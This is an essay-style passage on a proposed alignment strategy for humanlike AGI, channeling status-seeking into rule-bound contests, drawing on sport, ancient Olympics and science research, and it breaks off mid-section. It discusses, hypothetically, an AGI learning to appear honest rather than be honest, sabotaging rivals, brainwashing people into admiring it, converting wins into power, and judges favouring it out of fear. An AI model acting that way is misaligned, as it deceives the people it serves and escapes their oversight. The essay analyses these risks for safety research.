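# Channeling status competition into contained contests as a design strategy for humanlike AGI

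## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Channeling status competition into contained contests is a proposed design strategy for humanlike artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A humanlike AGI would also learn and choose by the same broad principles as the human brain, so it might come to care, as people do, about its standing in the eyes of others. People often seek standing in competitions with agreed rules, such as chess tournaments, races to publish a result, and town council elections. The proposal is to let an AGI that wants standing seek it in similar contests, where winning does little harm or some good.

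Nobody appears to have published a fully developed version of this idea, but several writers have published parts of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the argument about humans in 1936, while defending moderate inequalities of wealth. He thought that chances to make money divert dangerous tendencies that might otherwise lead to cruelty or a reckless pursuit of personal power, and that it is better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". In his 2023 book *In Defence of Competition*, the sociologist Jonathan Hearn writes that wars, feuds and struggles among elites occur in every period, but that liberal societies led the way in the "domestication of competition". By this he means that they moved conflict over power, resources and status into arenas with rules, where companies, parties, universities and charities compete while overt violence stays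 in check.

The closest work in AI is by Steven Byrnes, who asks whether human social drives could be a starting point for an AGI's motivations. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes many of the mechanisms the proposal would need, although Byrnes would probably leave status-seeking out of an AGI.

### Prestige and dominance

Status is a person's or agent's standing in the eyes of others. A status drive is a motivation to gain that standing for its own sake, not only for what else it brings. Every human society has differences of rank. Cheng et al. (2013) point out that even the most egalitarian foragers have them, often despite norms that partly suppress them, and that high-ranking people tend to have outsized influence in their group.

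Status can rest on admiration or fear. A violin teacher has prestige when her pupils listen closely to her opinions because she plays so well, while a landlord has dominance when his tenants laugh at his jokes because he could evict them. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White distinguished freely given deference from status based on force or the threat of force, and proposed an explanation for the origin of prestige. Humans learn a great deal by copying, and learners who copy the most successful people do better than those who copy anyone. Learners also copy more faithfully if they can stay near the person for a long time, so they offer deference, and even flattery, in exchange for access. Once many people do this, a newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can start by copying whoever already receives deference.

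Later researchers have kept the distinction. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, trace dominance to aggression and intimidation, and prestige to competence or the ability to generate benefits. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) start from the same two routes to status in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, their study of social networks in rural Colombia. According to Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, prestigious people may also give something back by passing on valued knowledge, spurring the group to cooperate and contributing to collective projects.

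The proposal therefore aims at prestige. If an AGI wins admiration by developing vaccines, people at least benefit from the vaccines. Byrnes suspects that the human desire for dominance comes from a separate drive to feel feared. If he is right, designers could leave out that drive and keep the desire for admiration.

Prestige also has hazards. According to Henrich and Gil-White, people decide whom to admire partly by following the crowd, so an agent can gain prestige by looking admired as well as by being good at something. Even freely given admiration is also a form of power, because rank brings influence.

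### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

A brain-like AGI, in Byrnes's sense, would run on a version of the human brain's algorithms. No one has built one. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily come earlier or later. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* summarizes the design as having two main parts, a learning system and a reward function.

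The learning system starts with almost no information about the world. It builds a model by predicting what it will sense next, uses the model to simulate what would follow from a possible action, and estimates how good or bad the result would be. The reward function is a separate part that scores events. In humans, it scores pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as one or the other. Each score adjusts the learning system's estimates, which over time become desires. Byrnes holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these scores. He places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and much of the learning in the cortex.

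Programmers who built a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function themselves. They could write whatever they liked, but they could not leave it empty, because a wish to help people or to win would not appear by itself. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, which would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero.

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch and think that evolution built specialised modules into it. If they are right, some of human competitiveness may depend on modules that a copied reward function would not reproduce. Byrnes's emphasis on reward does have outside support. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, says that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have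 left training signals "deeply underexplored", and suggests that the brain has many specific training signals.

According to Byrnes, today's language models get most of their abilities from imitating human writing, so a model that competes politely may be copying polite competitors. Its behavior is weak evidence of how an agent that learns from reward would act. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its release, so its designers could not control everything it learned about how to be admired, even though they could choose the contests in its early training.

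### Approval Reward

Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for an innate human reward for being thought well of by people one likes or admires. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he writes that it fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Each person feels good or bad depending on how the other seems to feel, and so wants the other to like both them and what they are doing.

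Suppose Zoe is the best climber at a local gym and Sam is a beginner who admires her. When Sam gets up a hard route, Zoe grins at him. Her pleasure sets off Approval Reward in his brain, and he comes to place more value on whatever led up to the grin. After a few months he wants to climb hard routes and to be known as someone who climbs them, which is status-seeking. The same reward also produces norm-following. Zoe despises climbers who claim a route after resting on the rope. She nods when Sam admits to a rest and winces when someone else is evasive about one, and Sam comes to want to report his climbs honestly.

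It can also work when Zoe is at home. Sam can imagine her reaction, and Byrnes thinks that imagining it is itself somewhat rewarding, which feeds into pride and self-image. Sam may then report a solo climb honestly because he thinks of himself as an honest climber. This matters to the proposal because a contest needs competitors who want to win and want to do so fairly. But Zoe can reward only what she sees or believes. Byrnes worries that a learning system will learn "coming across as honest" more readily than honesty, because people react to appearances in the moment.

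Byrnes pairs Approval Reward with Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. An AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might maximise pleasure with no regard for what people want, and he imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward instead encourages respect for other people's preferences and pride in keeping their norms. A designer who wants those effects may also get status-seeking. The case for channeling status-seeking into contained contests is much stronger if programmers can't easily remove it while keeping those effects.

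### Contained contests

A contained contest is a competition with agreed entrants, rules and judges, a scale for ranking the entrants, and limited stakes. A weekend chess tournament is one example. The organisers publish a list of players, everyone knows the rules, an arbiter settles disputes, and the final table ranks the players. Whoever comes last loses an entry fee and some rating points, but not their job or home.

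Limited stakes do much to keep a contest contained, because a competitor who has little to lose by being beaten has less reason to cheat or disrupt the contest. It is harder to say how limited the stakes must be. Keynes thought there was a justification for significant inequalities of income and wealth, but not for ones as large as those of his own day. The choice of judges also matters, especially for an agent that wants esteem. When people decide who has done well, rather than an instrument such as a stopwatch, the competitor has a motive to flatter or otherwise influence them.

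Rivalry can escape a contained contest in two ways. Spillover is rivalry that starts or grows in a contest and then affects conduct outside it, as when two players fall out over a disputed draw and spend the next year blocking each other's promotions at work. Conversion is the use of a win in one contest to gain power, wealth or rank somewhere else, and it can happen without ill feeling. Some conversion is useful, as when a hospital promotes the surgeon with the best results. Hearn (2023) discusses the damaging kind in *The Critique of Competition*, arguing that competition works best inside bounded spheres such as business, democracy and science, and that many of its worst distortions come from crossing the boundaries, as when money interferes with politics.

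Hearn concedes that the boundaries have not held. Power attracts power, he writes, and competition has helped produce very rich people and very large corporations. He defends competition partly because it also gives people their main terms for objecting to those results, as when they complain that the playing field is not level. This defence assumes the people who complain still have some way to make the winners listen.

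### Contests or shared achievements

The proposal has a competitive version and a cooperative one. In the competitive version, designers tie the AGI's status drive to contests, and the AGI tries to rank high among its rivals. In the cooperative version, they tie the drive to cooperative achievements, which are results that several parties can reach only together and share credit for, such as ridding a region of malaria.

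A contest gives a clear measure of success and lets judges compare competitors' work. But only one competitor can come first, so an agent can also rise by making its rivals do worse. An agent driven by rank will value sabotage as much as honest improvement unless it has another motive not to. A shared achievement removes that incentive during the work, since sabotaging a partner would ruin the project, but the partners may later compete over who deserves the credit.

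In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) link prestige to cooperation within groups and to the rise of prosocial leaders, which lends some theoretical support to the cooperative version. People often mix the two versions, as when members of a research team cooperate with one another while competing with a rival team.

### Four questions for every case

Whether any of this would work turns on four questions, which apply to a football league as much as to an AGI.

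Contained contests could satisfy an agent's drive to compete or strengthen it. Keynes's image of harmless channels suggests a more or less fixed amount of drive that needs an outlet. He acknowledged the objection that people accumulate money as a means to power over others, but replied that at least sometimes they pursue money instead of power. There is no general reason to expect that competing would use up an artificial learner's drive. Reward ordinarily strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, so a win could strengthen the agent's drive to win again. Food, by contrast, stops being rewarding after a meal, and designers would have to decide whether a reward for status should fade in the same way.

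Competitors may keep to the rules because of the referee, the fear of disgrace, or pride in playing fair. These motives can look identical to spectators, but they fail under different conditions. A referee's penalties don't deter someone who is sure of escaping detection, and disqualification doesn't deter someone who has stopped caring about the game. Pride might still keep competitors to the rules in both cases, if they really have it.

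An AGI that wins a contest might be able to convert the win into power elsewhere. Its designers could try to withhold winnings such as money, computing power or freedom from supervision, but trust would be harder to withhold. People give responsibility to those whose work they admire, so an AGI that won its prestige honestly would probably receive more control over things that matter without asking for it.

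Human contests mostly take place among people who cannot overpower the judges, the other entrants and the police together, but a superintelligence might be able to. Byrnes warns that an AI that powerful, if it wanted human admiration, could brainwash people into adoring it. He went back and forth on whether Approval Reward can work at all without a rough balance of power, since much human decency seems to depend on some chance of getting caught. He now thinks that motives such as pride in one's honesty can survive an extreme imbalance, but only if the designers set up the right conditions for them.

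## Sport: does it drain rivalry or feed it?

Sport is the contained contest most people know best, and writers have long disagreed about whether it uses up hostility or produces more. The case for sport as an outlet owes much to Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who wrote *On Aggression* (1963). Lorenz believed that aggression builds up in an animal even without provocation, so an animal with no suitable opponent will eventually attack whatever is nearby. He had seen this in cichlids, a family of territorial fish, where a male living alone with his mate was liable to attack her. When Lorenz put a second pair behind a pane of glass in the same tank, the males threatened each other through the glass and left their mates in peace. If algae clouded the glass, a male would become rough with his mate again until somebody cleaned it.

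Lorenz thought that sport could discharge people's aggression harmlessly, as the glass did for the fish. He also thought it would teach people to fight by rules, and that contests between countries would give national fervour an outlet other than war. Keynes's case for money-making relies on a similar idea. Heelas (1983) calls this idea catharsis and contrasts it with the view that people learn aggression from their culture. In a 1974 interview, however, Lorenz said he was no longer sure that watching aggressive sport had any cathartic effect.

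George Orwell had argued the opposite in *The Sporting Spirit* in December 1945, after the Moscow football club Dynamo toured Britain. At least two of its four matches caused bad feeling, and a British and a Russian player reportedly came to blows. Orwell accepted that people on a village green can play for fun and exercise. But he wrote that when players feel defeat will disgrace them and some larger group, sport arouses "the most savage combative instincts". The spectators worried him more than the players did. In Burma he had seen supporters break through a police line and disable the opposing goalkeeper at a critical moment. He thought international matches made hatred between nations worse, but he did not consider sport a main cause of it, since he saw mass sport and nationalism as products of the same causes.

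Lorenz's fish all competed, but most people at a football match only watch. A player might come off the pitch exhausted and friendly while thousands of spectators go home angry, so both men could be partly right.

### Sipes's test

The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested the two views in 1973. If sport is an outlet, he reasoned, peaceful societies should have more combative sports than warlike ones, because their members have fewer other ways to discharge aggression. If sport and war come from the same values, they should occur together. Sipes took ten warlike and ten peaceful societies from the ethnographic record and looked for sports in which opponents fought each other or acted out a battle. Nine of the warlike societies had such sports, but only two of the peaceful ones did. A difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Sipes also looked at the United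 States over several decades and found no sign that combative sports and war substituted for each other.

This is good evidence against the simple outlet theory. But twenty societies is a small sample, and someone had to judge which societies were warlike and which games were combative. The comparison also can't show that sport causes war, because a society that expects to fight may encourage its boys to wrestle to prepare them. Deaner and Smith cite work in which combative games were associated with homicide as well as warfare, and *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004) links warfare to warlike sports, severe punishments and malevolent magic. In such societies, sport may be one symptom of a general readiness for violence, and getting rid of it might change very little.

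### Countries that barely reached the World Cup

To get closer to cause and effect, the political scientist Andrew Bertoli compared countries that barely qualified for the football World Cup with countries that barely missed. Comparing all qualifiers with all other countries would prove little, because the two groups may differ in size, wealth or national pride, and any of these could affect how often they threaten their neighbours. Between 1958 and 2010, many countries qualified by playing a round of games against one another and finishing near the top of a table. In Bertoli's example, Switzerland might qualify with 15 points while Portugal misses out with 14. One deflected shot could have reversed their places, so luck largely decides which of them qualifies, much as random assignment decides which patients get a treatment in a medical trial.

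Bertoli's sample contained 142 countries that had qualified or missed out by a narrow margin, two points or less according to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017). The two groups had similar politics, economies, populations and past levels of aggression. Bertoli then counted the military disputes that each country started, meaning occasions when it explicitly threatened, displayed or used force against another state. Researchers often count disputes because wars happen too rarely for most statistical tests.

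The countries that barely qualified became much more aggressive during the World Cup year than those that did not qualify. Bertoli puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at under 1%. The qualifiers' disputes also tended to be more serious. On a scale where 1 is a threat to use force and 20 is the start of a war between states, the median over the next two years was 15 for the qualifiers and 11 for the others. Of the disputes the qualifiers started, 72% were attempts to revise the status quo, compared with 54% for the others. The news site Inverse quotes Bertoli's estimate that going to the World Cup raises a state's aggression by about two-fifths as much as a revolution does, with the effect lasting until about the second year after the tournament.

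The comparison does not show why governments behaved this way. Bertoli attributes it to a surge of nationalism produced by the tournament, and some of his other results fit that explanation. The effect came from countries where football is the favourite sport, while countries such as the United States showed no apparent change. It was also larger in non-democracies, which have a history of using sport to win public support for aggressive foreign policies. If leaders were doing this, part of the effect came from people outside the contest deliberately using national feeling. Bertoli found a similar rise in aggression when he repeated the comparison with 78 countries that had narrowly made or missed regional championships, such as the African Cup of Nations.

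The evidence about countries that played each other is thinner. Among pairs of World Cup opponents, the number with at least one military dispute rose from nine before the tournament to 14 afterwards. That is only five more pairs, though Dartmouth reports it as a 56% increase in the likelihood of aggression. Total disputes between opponents rose from nine to 21, which could partly reflect repeated disputes between a few pairs.

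Trade data offer a larger sample and capture a milder kind of hostility. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) describes a study in which Bertoli and George Yin examined countries that had met in the group stage between 1930 and 2014. The organisers draw the groups by lot, which gave the researchers a second source of random variation. Of 590 pairs that met, 486 had usable trade figures, and 41% of those traded less in the World Cup year than in the year before. To test whether 41% was unusual, Bertoli and Yin simulated the draw many times and checked how often trade fell between countries drawn together. They estimated that playing each other made a fall in trade 12% more likely, or 17% more likely when football was the most popular sport in both countries.

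Most opponents, then, did not trade less. Bertoli later looked at which side was responsible for the falls in trade, and reports in *Politics on the Podium* that losing countries seem to import less from the countries that beat them. The rules of football give a losing country no way to punish the winner after the match, but its importers and consumers can buy less from the winning country.

### Victories that reduced ethnic division

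Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, found that big football matches in sub-Saharan Africa brought people within a country closer together, which is evidence against the idea that sport simply makes people more hostile. They used the Afrobarometer, a large survey that asks people whether they feel more attached to their nation or to their ethnic group. Interviewers happened to be at work in the 15 days before or after 69 official matches of national teams, so the economists could compare people who answered just before a match with people of the same country and language group who answered just after it. The sample included more than 37,000 people in 25 countries.

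After a victory, the share of people who put their ethnic group ahead of their nation fell by 5.3 percentage points, or 37%, from about one in seven. Draws and defeats had no clear effect. Trust in people of other ethnic groups rose by 14 percentage points after a victory, or 30% of its average level, although that figure comes from a single survey round of about 8,000 respondents. People also became more willing to have neighbours from other ethnic groups. They did not become more optimistic about the economy or more approving of their president, which suggests the change was more than a good mood.

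Victories mattered most when people had a strong sense of a shared opponent. Wins in friendly matches had almost no effect, while wins against traditional rivals had a considerably larger effect than other wins, though fewer than a tenth of the respondents had lived through such a match. The effect of a win was also about 50% larger when the ethnic diversity of the players was one standard deviation higher. Depetris-Chauvin and his co-authors think a mixed team may serve as a role model because it lets people watch members of different groups succeed together.

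They then asked whether football affected actual violence, using a comparison much like Bertoli's. They looked only at teams whose qualification for the Africa Cup of Nations was still undecided on the last day. In one 2012 qualifying group, for example, Mali failed to beat Liberia but went through on a difference of one goal, while Cape Verde and Zimbabwe went out. There were 49 narrow qualifications and 60 narrow failures between 1997 and 2015. Over the following six months, the qualifying countries had about 9% fewer episodes of civil conflict than the others, relative to the period before. This difference came from a fall in conflict in the countries that qualified rather than a rise in those that missed out.

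The economists Delpeyrou and Bertoli (Simone, not Andrew) dispute this last result in *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (2024). They rechecked the data and found 41 errors in the 109 cases. Correcting these substantially weakened the evidence, and several versions of the analysis no longer showed a detectable effect. They also ran the original study's check for differences that existed before qualification, which cast doubt on most of the versions that still showed an effect.

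Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) replied in *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* that most of the supposed errors were differences of judgement, that their own choices were better, and that their main results held even with the proposed changes. The dispute concerns only the civil conflict results, so it seems reasonable to put more weight on the changes in attitudes found in the surveys than on the 9%.

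Even if the 9% is right, it gives little support to the outlet theory. Football seems instead to have changed whom people saw as on their side. If matches drained people's aggression, a tense defeat should presumably drain it about as well as a tense victory, yet only victories changed how people saw other ethnic groups. The estimated effect also barely changed when Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues left out the weeks of the tournament itself, so football did not simply keep potential fighters busy in front of the television.

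### Who counts as one of us

This also explains how both findings can hold. A national team gives people in a country a common cause against other countries. A Yoruba and an Igbo supporter in Lagos may distrust each other in an election but still want the same result when Nigeria plays Ghana, and the same match may make both of them like Ghanaians a little less. Bertoli measured conduct between countries, while the African study measured conduct within them. Their evidence overlaps, because Bertoli's regional comparison included the African Cup of Nations. Narrowly qualifying for a single tournament may have made some governments more aggressive abroad and also reduced fighting among their citizens.

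Direct evidence that sport hardens attitudes towards outsiders is patchier. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues estimated that victories raised dislike of foreign neighbours by about 10%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Bertoli mentions another study of African football in which winning strengthened bonds between fellow citizens and worsened attitudes to refugees.

People can see immigrants as part of the nation or as outsiders. Pinto (2024), in *Sports nationalism and xenophobia*, compared daily records of attacks on immigrants in Germany from 2014 to 2018 with the results of the German national team. Attacks rose in the days after a defeat and fell in the days after a victory. Pinto thinks that winning puts people in an inclusive mood, in which they count immigrants as part of the nation, and that losing makes them look for outsiders. Mesut Özil, a German-born player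 with Turkish ancestry who won the World Cup with Germany in 2014, wrote that the football association's president saw him as German when the team won and "an immigrant when we lose".

In England, too, tolerance seems to have depended on results. Hate crimes in Liverpool dropped substantially after the Egyptian forward Mohamed Salah joined the city's club in 2017, according to research that Bertoli describes. Salah was a record-breaking scorer. But when three black players missed penalties for England in the Euro 2020 final, they received racist abuse.

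Defeat can also affect people who have no stake in the contest. In *Do Politically Irrelevant Events Cause Conflict?*, Kikuta and Uesugi (2022) studied how about 15,000 close matches in the top European club competitions affected the home countries of the African players involved. Compared with a draw, a narrow defeat increased the number of peaceful protests there, especially those against the central government, but did not increase riots or armed conflict. Trust in the country's leader also fell for a while, although he had nothing to do with the result. Narrow victories brought leaders no matching benefit. Kikuta and Uesugi conclude that supporters blame politicians for bad luck but don't credit them for good luck.

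The unifying effect of victory is awkward for the proposal because only one side can win a match. The studies also suggest that a well-run contest can do harm through people outside it. Referees more or less kept the players to the laws of football, but they had no authority over ministers, importers or men who attacked immigrants, none of whom had agreed to any rules. An AGI that competed for a company or a country would have human supporters too, and they and its opponents' supporters could come to hate each other even if the AGI treated its opponents with perfect courtesy.

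Organisers could try to reduce this by changing who plays whom. Bertoli's suggestions, as listed by Dartmouth, include keeping rival countries apart, refusing hosting rights to countries involved in nationalist conflicts, and letting countries enter as small regional blocs. The last is the most interesting because it would put rival countries on the same side. France and Germany might get on better for a few weeks if they shared a team, although their joint supporters could then turn on some other region. The randomised sports leagues discussed later test more directly what happens when members of hostile groups play on the same team.

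### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was the largest so far, with 48 teams, several of them from countries at war. In *The 2026 World Cup*, published just before the tournament, Cha and Lim (2026) counted how often countries in an active conflict or dispute have qualified for the same World Cup. Across 23 tournaments, such pairs never made up more than 1.1% of the possible match-ups, and they have met only four times. In 2026 there were four such pairs, including Iran and the United States, which were then at war with each other. The draw put the two countries in each pair in different groups, so no pair could meet before the knockout rounds.

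Those figures make the World Cup look peaceful partly because of which countries take part, which has little to do with sport calming anyone down. Teams qualify by being good at football, and most pairs of enemies don't include two good teams. Football's governing body has also excluded some of the countries most likely to cause trouble, including Yugoslavia in 1994 and Russia in 2026. Cha and Lim doubt that matches can produce peace by themselves. They think the table-tennis visits that helped bring China and the United States together in the early 1970s worked because the two governments were already holding serious secret talks.

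In countries with internal conflicts, journalists and aid organisations reported scenes much like those one would expect from the African study. Yahya Rana, in *The surprising link between the World Cup and conflict*, counts ten teams from countries with internal conflict or insecurity. In Bunia, in the violent east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, people packed the viewing centres for every match of the national team. Residents of Port-au-Prince cleaned the streets and watched together during blackouts, and when Haiti qualified the previous November, even the gangs that control most of the city celebrated. These scenes show that people enjoyed the matches together, but not whether they fought less afterwards. Nobody can yet repeat Bertoli's comparison for 2026, because it follows countries for two years after the tournament.

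### Olympic victors who wanted more

Conversion requires only admiration, not hard feelings, and ancient Greek athletes were widely admired. In classical Athens, an Olympic victor received meals at public expense for life.

Cylon, an Athenian nobleman, won at Olympia in the seventh century BC and later tried to make himself tyrant of Athens. Herodotus writes that he grew proud, gathered a band of men his own age and tried to seize the Acropolis, the city's citadel. In the fuller version in the first book of Thucydides' history, the oracle at Delphi told Cylon to act during the greatest festival of Zeus. He took this to mean the Olympic festival, partly because it seemed fitting for a man who had won there, though Thucydides points out that the oracle might have meant a festival nearer home. The Athenians came in from the countryside and besieged him until food and water ran short. Cylon escaped,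 but his followers surrendered on a promise of safety and the Athenians killed them.

It is hard to say how much Cylon's Olympic victory contributed to his attempted coup, because his father-in-law, the tyrant of neighbouring Megara, also lent him troops. The victory seems to have given him fame, confidence and a date for the coup, but these were not enough once ordinary Athenians resisted.

Alcibiades turned his victories into power more successfully, because he asked for something the Athenians were willing to give. In 415 BC they had chosen him as one of three commanders for an invasion of Sicily. Nicias, another commander, opposed the invasion and hinted that Alcibiades wanted the command to help pay for his expensive horses. In Thucydides (6.16), Alcibiades replies that he has a better right to command than others and offers the horses as evidence. He had entered seven chariots at Olympia,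 more than any private person before him, and had taken first, second and fourth place. He says that other Greeks had believed war had worn Athens out, and that his display made them think the city even stronger than it was.

This argument has some merit, since a show of wealth can make enemies hesitate. But it is very weak evidence that a man can lead a fleet. The crown at Olympia went to the owner of the winning horses, who didn't have to drive them, so the result mostly measured money and an eye for horses. The Athenians confirmed the invasion with more enthusiasm than before. Soon after the fleet sailed, they recalled Alcibiades to face a charge of impiety, and he fled to Sparta. Two years later the enemy destroyed the whole force.

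Thucydides thought Alcibiades managed the war very well, and that the Athenians harmed themselves by giving command to others because they distrusted the way he lived. Chariot racing therefore doesn't fully explain that disaster. His racing victories made him look impressive but didn't help voters judge whether he would be a good or safe general.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that success in one sphere of life should not bring advantages in another. The judges at Olympia could not have enforced that separation. Neither Cylon nor Alcibiades needed to break a rule of the games to use his victory as he did, so any check on them had to come from Athens.

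### Judges who feared a competitor

The Greeks took cheating at the games seriously. Pausanias, a travel writer of the second century AD, saw a row of bronze statues of Zeus at Olympia that the organisers had paid for with fines from athletes who broke the rules. The first six dated from 388 BC, when a boxer called Eupolus bribed his opponents. The statues stood near the entrance to the stadium, where later competitors passed them on the way in, so athletes had reason to fear public disgrace as well as a fine.

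The judges could sometimes punish the powerful too. In 420 BC the people of Elis, who ran the games, banned the Spartans for refusing to pay a fine. A rich Spartan named Lichas entered his chariot in the name of the Boeotians, a people allied to Sparta. When it won, he walked onto the course and crowned the driver to show that the chariot was his, and the officials had him beaten. According to Thucydides, everybody at the festival feared the Spartan army would come. The Eleans had prepared for this by posting their own armed men, with a thousand soldiers from Argos, a thousand from Mantinea and some Athenian cavalry in support. The Spartans stayed at home. The officials could enforce the rules against Lichas because armed men were ready to protect them.

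Nobody could have protected the Olympic judges from Nero. The Roman emperor competed at the Greek festivals in AD 67, and at Olympia he drove a ten-horse chariot. The biographer Suetonius writes that he fell out, climbed back in with help, and gave up before the end of the race. The judges crowned him anyway, and when he left Greece he gave them Roman citizenship and a large sum of money.

Nero's case is odder than plain cheating because, in Suetonius's account, he cared intensely about the rules. Before performing, he spoke respectfully to the judges and told them that the result lay with fortune. In singing contests he didn't dare to clear his throat. Once, when he dropped his sceptre during a tragic role, he was terrified that he would be disqualified until another performer swore that nobody had noticed. He also bribed or slandered rivals and had the statues of earlier winners thrown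 into latrines. He seems to have wanted real victories, but his own power made them impossible. The judges knew what he could do to them, so he may not have needed to threaten them, and he could not have learned from the crown whether he had driven well.

This bears on whether an AGI far more capable than people would stay within a contest. It might keep every rule and want the judges to be honest, yet the judges could still favour it out of fear, or out of hope for what it could give them. If the AGI then learned from their praise, it would be learning from judgments biased by its own power. Pride in fair play, which Byrnes hopes might survive an extreme imbalance of power, would not by itself remove that bias. Someone would have to be able to protect the judges, as the armies of Argos and Mantinea did in 420 BC.

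Once Nero could no longer object, the Eleans left the festival at which he had competed and won out of their records. Pausanias noticed a century later that it was the only festival they had omitted.

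## Science: competing to be first

Science is a promising model for the proposal because a scientist who loses a race to a discovery can still use it, whereas a footballer gains nothing from an opponent's goal. Even if researchers care mostly about their own standing, everyone else gets the results.

Competition to be first in science depends on the priority rule, which credits a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed the rule in a 1957 paper on priority disputes. Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, credits that paper with showing that peer recognition is central to the rewards of science and to the ownership of ideas. Scientists can't stop other people from using a law of nature they discovered. They own it only in the sense that their colleagues know who found it, so they have to share the discovery to get that recognition.

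Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians competed under different rules, and they kept secrets. Scipione del Ferro found a way to solve one type of cubic equation and told almost nobody except his pupil Antonio Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a public contest in which each man set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia worked out a method just in time, solved all of Fior's problems and won. He then kept his method secret too, because it could win him the next contest, which could bring him pupils or a post. Gerolamo Cardano persuaded Tartaglia to reveal it by promising to keep it secret, but published it in 1545 after learning that del Ferro had found it first, which infuriated Tartaglia. If mathematicians had admired the first person to publish, Tartaglia would have had good reason to publish ten years earlier.

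### Ten researchers and two methods

The priority rule may also keep scientists from all working on the same idea. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community could keep some members on a less promising theory or method when each would sensibly prefer the better one. He answered that a desire for credit can keep them there, an idea the philosopher Michael Strevens developed in 2003.

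Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of a protein, and each must choose method A or method B. There is a 60% chance that only A can work, a 30% chance that only B can, and a 10% chance that neither can. Anyone using a workable method has a 50% chance of finding the structure. If several people find it, each is equally likely to be first.

If all ten researchers choose A, the method more likely to work, the chance that anyone succeeds is 60%, but each of them has only a 6% chance of being first. Someone who switches to B has no rivals there and a 15% chance. More researchers will switch until doing so no longer improves their chance of being first.

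| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of being first, for each on A | Chance of being first, for each on B | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.0% | – | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 6.7% | 15.0% | 75% |
| 8 | 2 | 7.5% | 11.3% | 82% |
| 7 | 3 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 9.8% | 7.0% | 87% |

Seven researchers settle on A and three on B. An eighth person on A would have a 7.5% chance, and a fourth on B would have 7%, so nobody gains by moving. Their chance of finding the structure is 86%, and no other split would raise it above 87%. Researchers who cared only about the answer could do slightly better by agreeing on a split, but some of them would have to take the less promising method for no personal gain. A company with thousands of AI agents would not need a prize for this, because it could assign them to methods.

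The example assumes that all ten know the odds and can see what the others are doing. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon think the argument depends too much on such assumptions. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the Kitcher and Strevens models behave quite differently. In a secretive field, a researcher who can't see that method A is crowded has no reason to switch.

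The example also assumes that the first answer is right. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule discourages people from checking. Repeating an experiment is the usual way to test a result, but the rule gives little or nothing to whoever comes second.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured how racing affects the quality of scientific work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. Time stamps in its records let them identify races, in which separate teams worked on an identical structure at the same time. The archive also holds measures of quality that are unrelated to a paper's fame, such as resolution, which reflects how much fine detail the experimental data can show and which a researcher cannot manipulate.

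Hill and Stein then estimated how important each protein would have looked at the start by predicting its future citations from facts a researcher could have known then, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

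Adjusting for complexity made little difference to the link between a protein's importance and the poor quality of its structure, so difficulty probably doesn't explain it. Hill and Stein found a weaker link among structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists were tasked with depositing a wide variety of structures to make later discoveries easier. These scientists had less reason to race, since only about 20% of their structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive also worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

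Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but this usually took a whole new experiment costing about $120,000. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

The stakes of a single race are not very high. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. Scientists rush anyway, perhaps because credit easily leads to grants, promotions and prizes. Designers therefore could not assume that an AGI competing for small prizes would work carefully. The example of the genomics groups suggests that a shared mission may improve quality more than a smaller prize would, although their members differed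 from other scientists in their jobs as well as their goals.

### A fraud that the noise gave away

The rushed researchers in Hill and Stein's study broke no rules, but a race can also tempt people to cheat. The post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* defends Kitcher on this point by suggesting that a rational glory-seeker would avoid fraud because exposure could ruin his career. However, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön committed fraud despite that risk.

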